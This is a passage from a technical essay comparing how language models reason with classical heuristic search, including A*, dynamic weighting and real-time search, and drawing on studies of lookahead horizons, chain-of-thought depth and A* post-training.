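| Cost so far and open list | Neither, unless the model writes them out | Yes, though some programs discard nodes | Yes |
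| Price of an error | Time, correctness or both | Time, a longer path or a wrong answer | Time only |

### Dynamic weighting and real-time search

Pohl's dynamic weighting, an older method, resembles a language model's behaviour more closely than plain A\* does. It puts the most weight on h at the start and lowers it to normal by the last step. Aoki and colleagues describe a similar pattern in language models, which rely on shortcuts early and choose more carefully near the answer. Pohl's reason for the weighting, that a rough sense of direction is most useful far from the goal, also applies to language models.

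*MMP-A\** (2026) applies a similar rule to a language model's advice. It keeps the estimate of LLM-A\* but multiplies the distance to the current waypoint by a factor that shrinks from one waypoint to the next. If the factor starts at 0.5 and halves with each waypoint, a distance of 4 km adds 2 km to the estimate for the first waypoint and 0.5 km for the third.

Dynamic weighting and a language model working alone both rely most on a shortcut in the early steps, but the model has no open list. Dynamic weighting can use a crude estimate early because every node it passes over stays on that list, and the cost of its path is at most (1 + e) × C\*. The model's early shortcuts affect every step after them.

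Korf's real-time search is closer to a language model in this respect, because it commits to each move. It can detect a goal within its lookahead, but beyond that its choices are only as good as its estimate. Aoki and colleagues explain their results similarly, by a limit on how many future steps a model can track.

The two analogies predict different curves. Under dynamic weighting, reliance on the shortcut should decline steadily. Under a fixed horizon, it should stay level while the answer is beyond the horizon and drop once the answer comes within it. The five-step stories gave only three points per model, too few to tell a steady decline from a sudden drop. Longer stories would help, because Pohl's extra weight depends on the fraction of the solution remaining, whereas a horizon depends on the number of steps. The table gives the extra weight at the next step, as a share of e, and assumes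 a horizon of three steps.

| Steps in the story | Steps taken | Steps remaining | Pohl's extra weight | Answer within the horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 | yes |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.63 | no |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 0.50 | no |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.38 | no |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.25 | yes |

The fourth row is the most useful because dynamic weighting predicts about as many distractors there as in the five-step story, while a horizon predicts many more.

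Averaging across stories could still mislead. If the horizon is two steps in some stories and five in others, the average declines smoothly even though every story has a sudden drop. An experimenter would have to run each story many times and examine its curve separately. Adding more plausible sentences at each step would also help distinguish the two kinds of heuristic, because a model with limited capacity should then have a shorter horizon, while Pohl's weight would stay the same.

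A further test would separate real-time search from matching only the next sentence. Suppose that after Peggy the model can go to Walter or to Ann, that Ann leads only to Judy's mother, and that Walter leads to Judy in three more steps. Neither of the next sentences mentions Judy. A searcher that looked two steps ahead and judged by shared names would choose Ann, while a model that matched only the next sentence would have no reason to prefer her.

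Existing results are mixed. Rameshkumar and colleagues saw accuracy collapse at long lookaheads, and sooner when there were more branches, which favours a horizon. Arghal and colleagues found a roughly linear decline with distance, but they averaged over many grids. The sudden jump Xu and colleagues saw on Parity is weaker evidence, because any method that counts digit by digit settles the answer only at the last digit. None of these experiments measured reliance on a shortcut at each distance, so the question is still open.

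### Whether long chains of thought supply the missing search

Recent models write long chains of thought in which they try one approach, drop it and try another. In principle, such a chain is a search that uses the text as its memory. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that a network with a fixed number of layers can't be expected to carry out a search of arbitrary length in one pass, but that it can if it writes down partial results and builds on them. A model could work through Dijkstra's algorithm in writing, and if it made no mistakes, it would find a shortest path.

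Models also benefit from searching more. In Chen and colleagues' tournament, GPT-OSS-120B considered more moves and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium effort, with nothing else changed. Cui and Ye found that Huginn also adjusts its effort, with an exploration phase that was 54 per cent shorter when they replaced plausible wrong options with unrelated ones.

The models' use of the search is less encouraging. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to turn the models' written reasoning into trees of moves and replies. The trees were 1.8 moves deep on average, compared with four to six for human players in earlier work. For a given number of first moves considered, deeper trees didn't predict more wins. The researchers then compared two accounts of how a model chooses its move. In the first, the model carries values back from the deepest positions in the tree. In the second, it scores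 only the positions one move ahead. The second account predicted the moves better for every model they fitted. It alone was right on 1,236 turns, and the first alone was right on 512.

Deleting paragraphs from the reasoning also suggested that the choice depended mainly on the shallow moves. The models wrote out deeper lines of play but made little use of them. The study could include only models whose full reasoning is visible, so the strongest commercial models may behave differently.

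Training can make a model's text look much more like A\*. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) trained small models on written-out A\* searches for logical proofs in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*. On one set of problems, a model with 3 billion parameters went from almost no correct proofs to 93.5 per cent. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, with worked examples in its prompt, reached 79.6 per cent.

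On problems with more possible steps, the training worked better when the A\* searches used an imperfect estimate than when they used the true distance. This may be because a search with perfect estimates makes few wrong turns, so its record contains few examples of recovering from them. The trained model lacks A\*'s guarantee, because it only imitates A\*'s output and can still make mistakes.

The reply is weakest on going back and stopping. *ARBOR* (2026) reports that models return to an abandoned branch in a fifth to seven tenths of cases, depending on the task. This mostly wastes tokens, because the model usually reaches the answer some other way. Leaving a finished solution is more serious. Between a sixth and a third of the failed attempts contained a complete correct solution, but the model then tried something else, and most of these attempts ended in a wrong answer or ran out of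 tokens.

A\* with an admissible estimate can't stop at a solution when a shorter one exists, because the estimate gives it a lower bound on every alternative. A chain of thought has no such bound. An external checker can confirm that the model's answer is valid and signal it to stop, but showing that no shorter solution exists still takes an exhaustive search or an admissible estimate.
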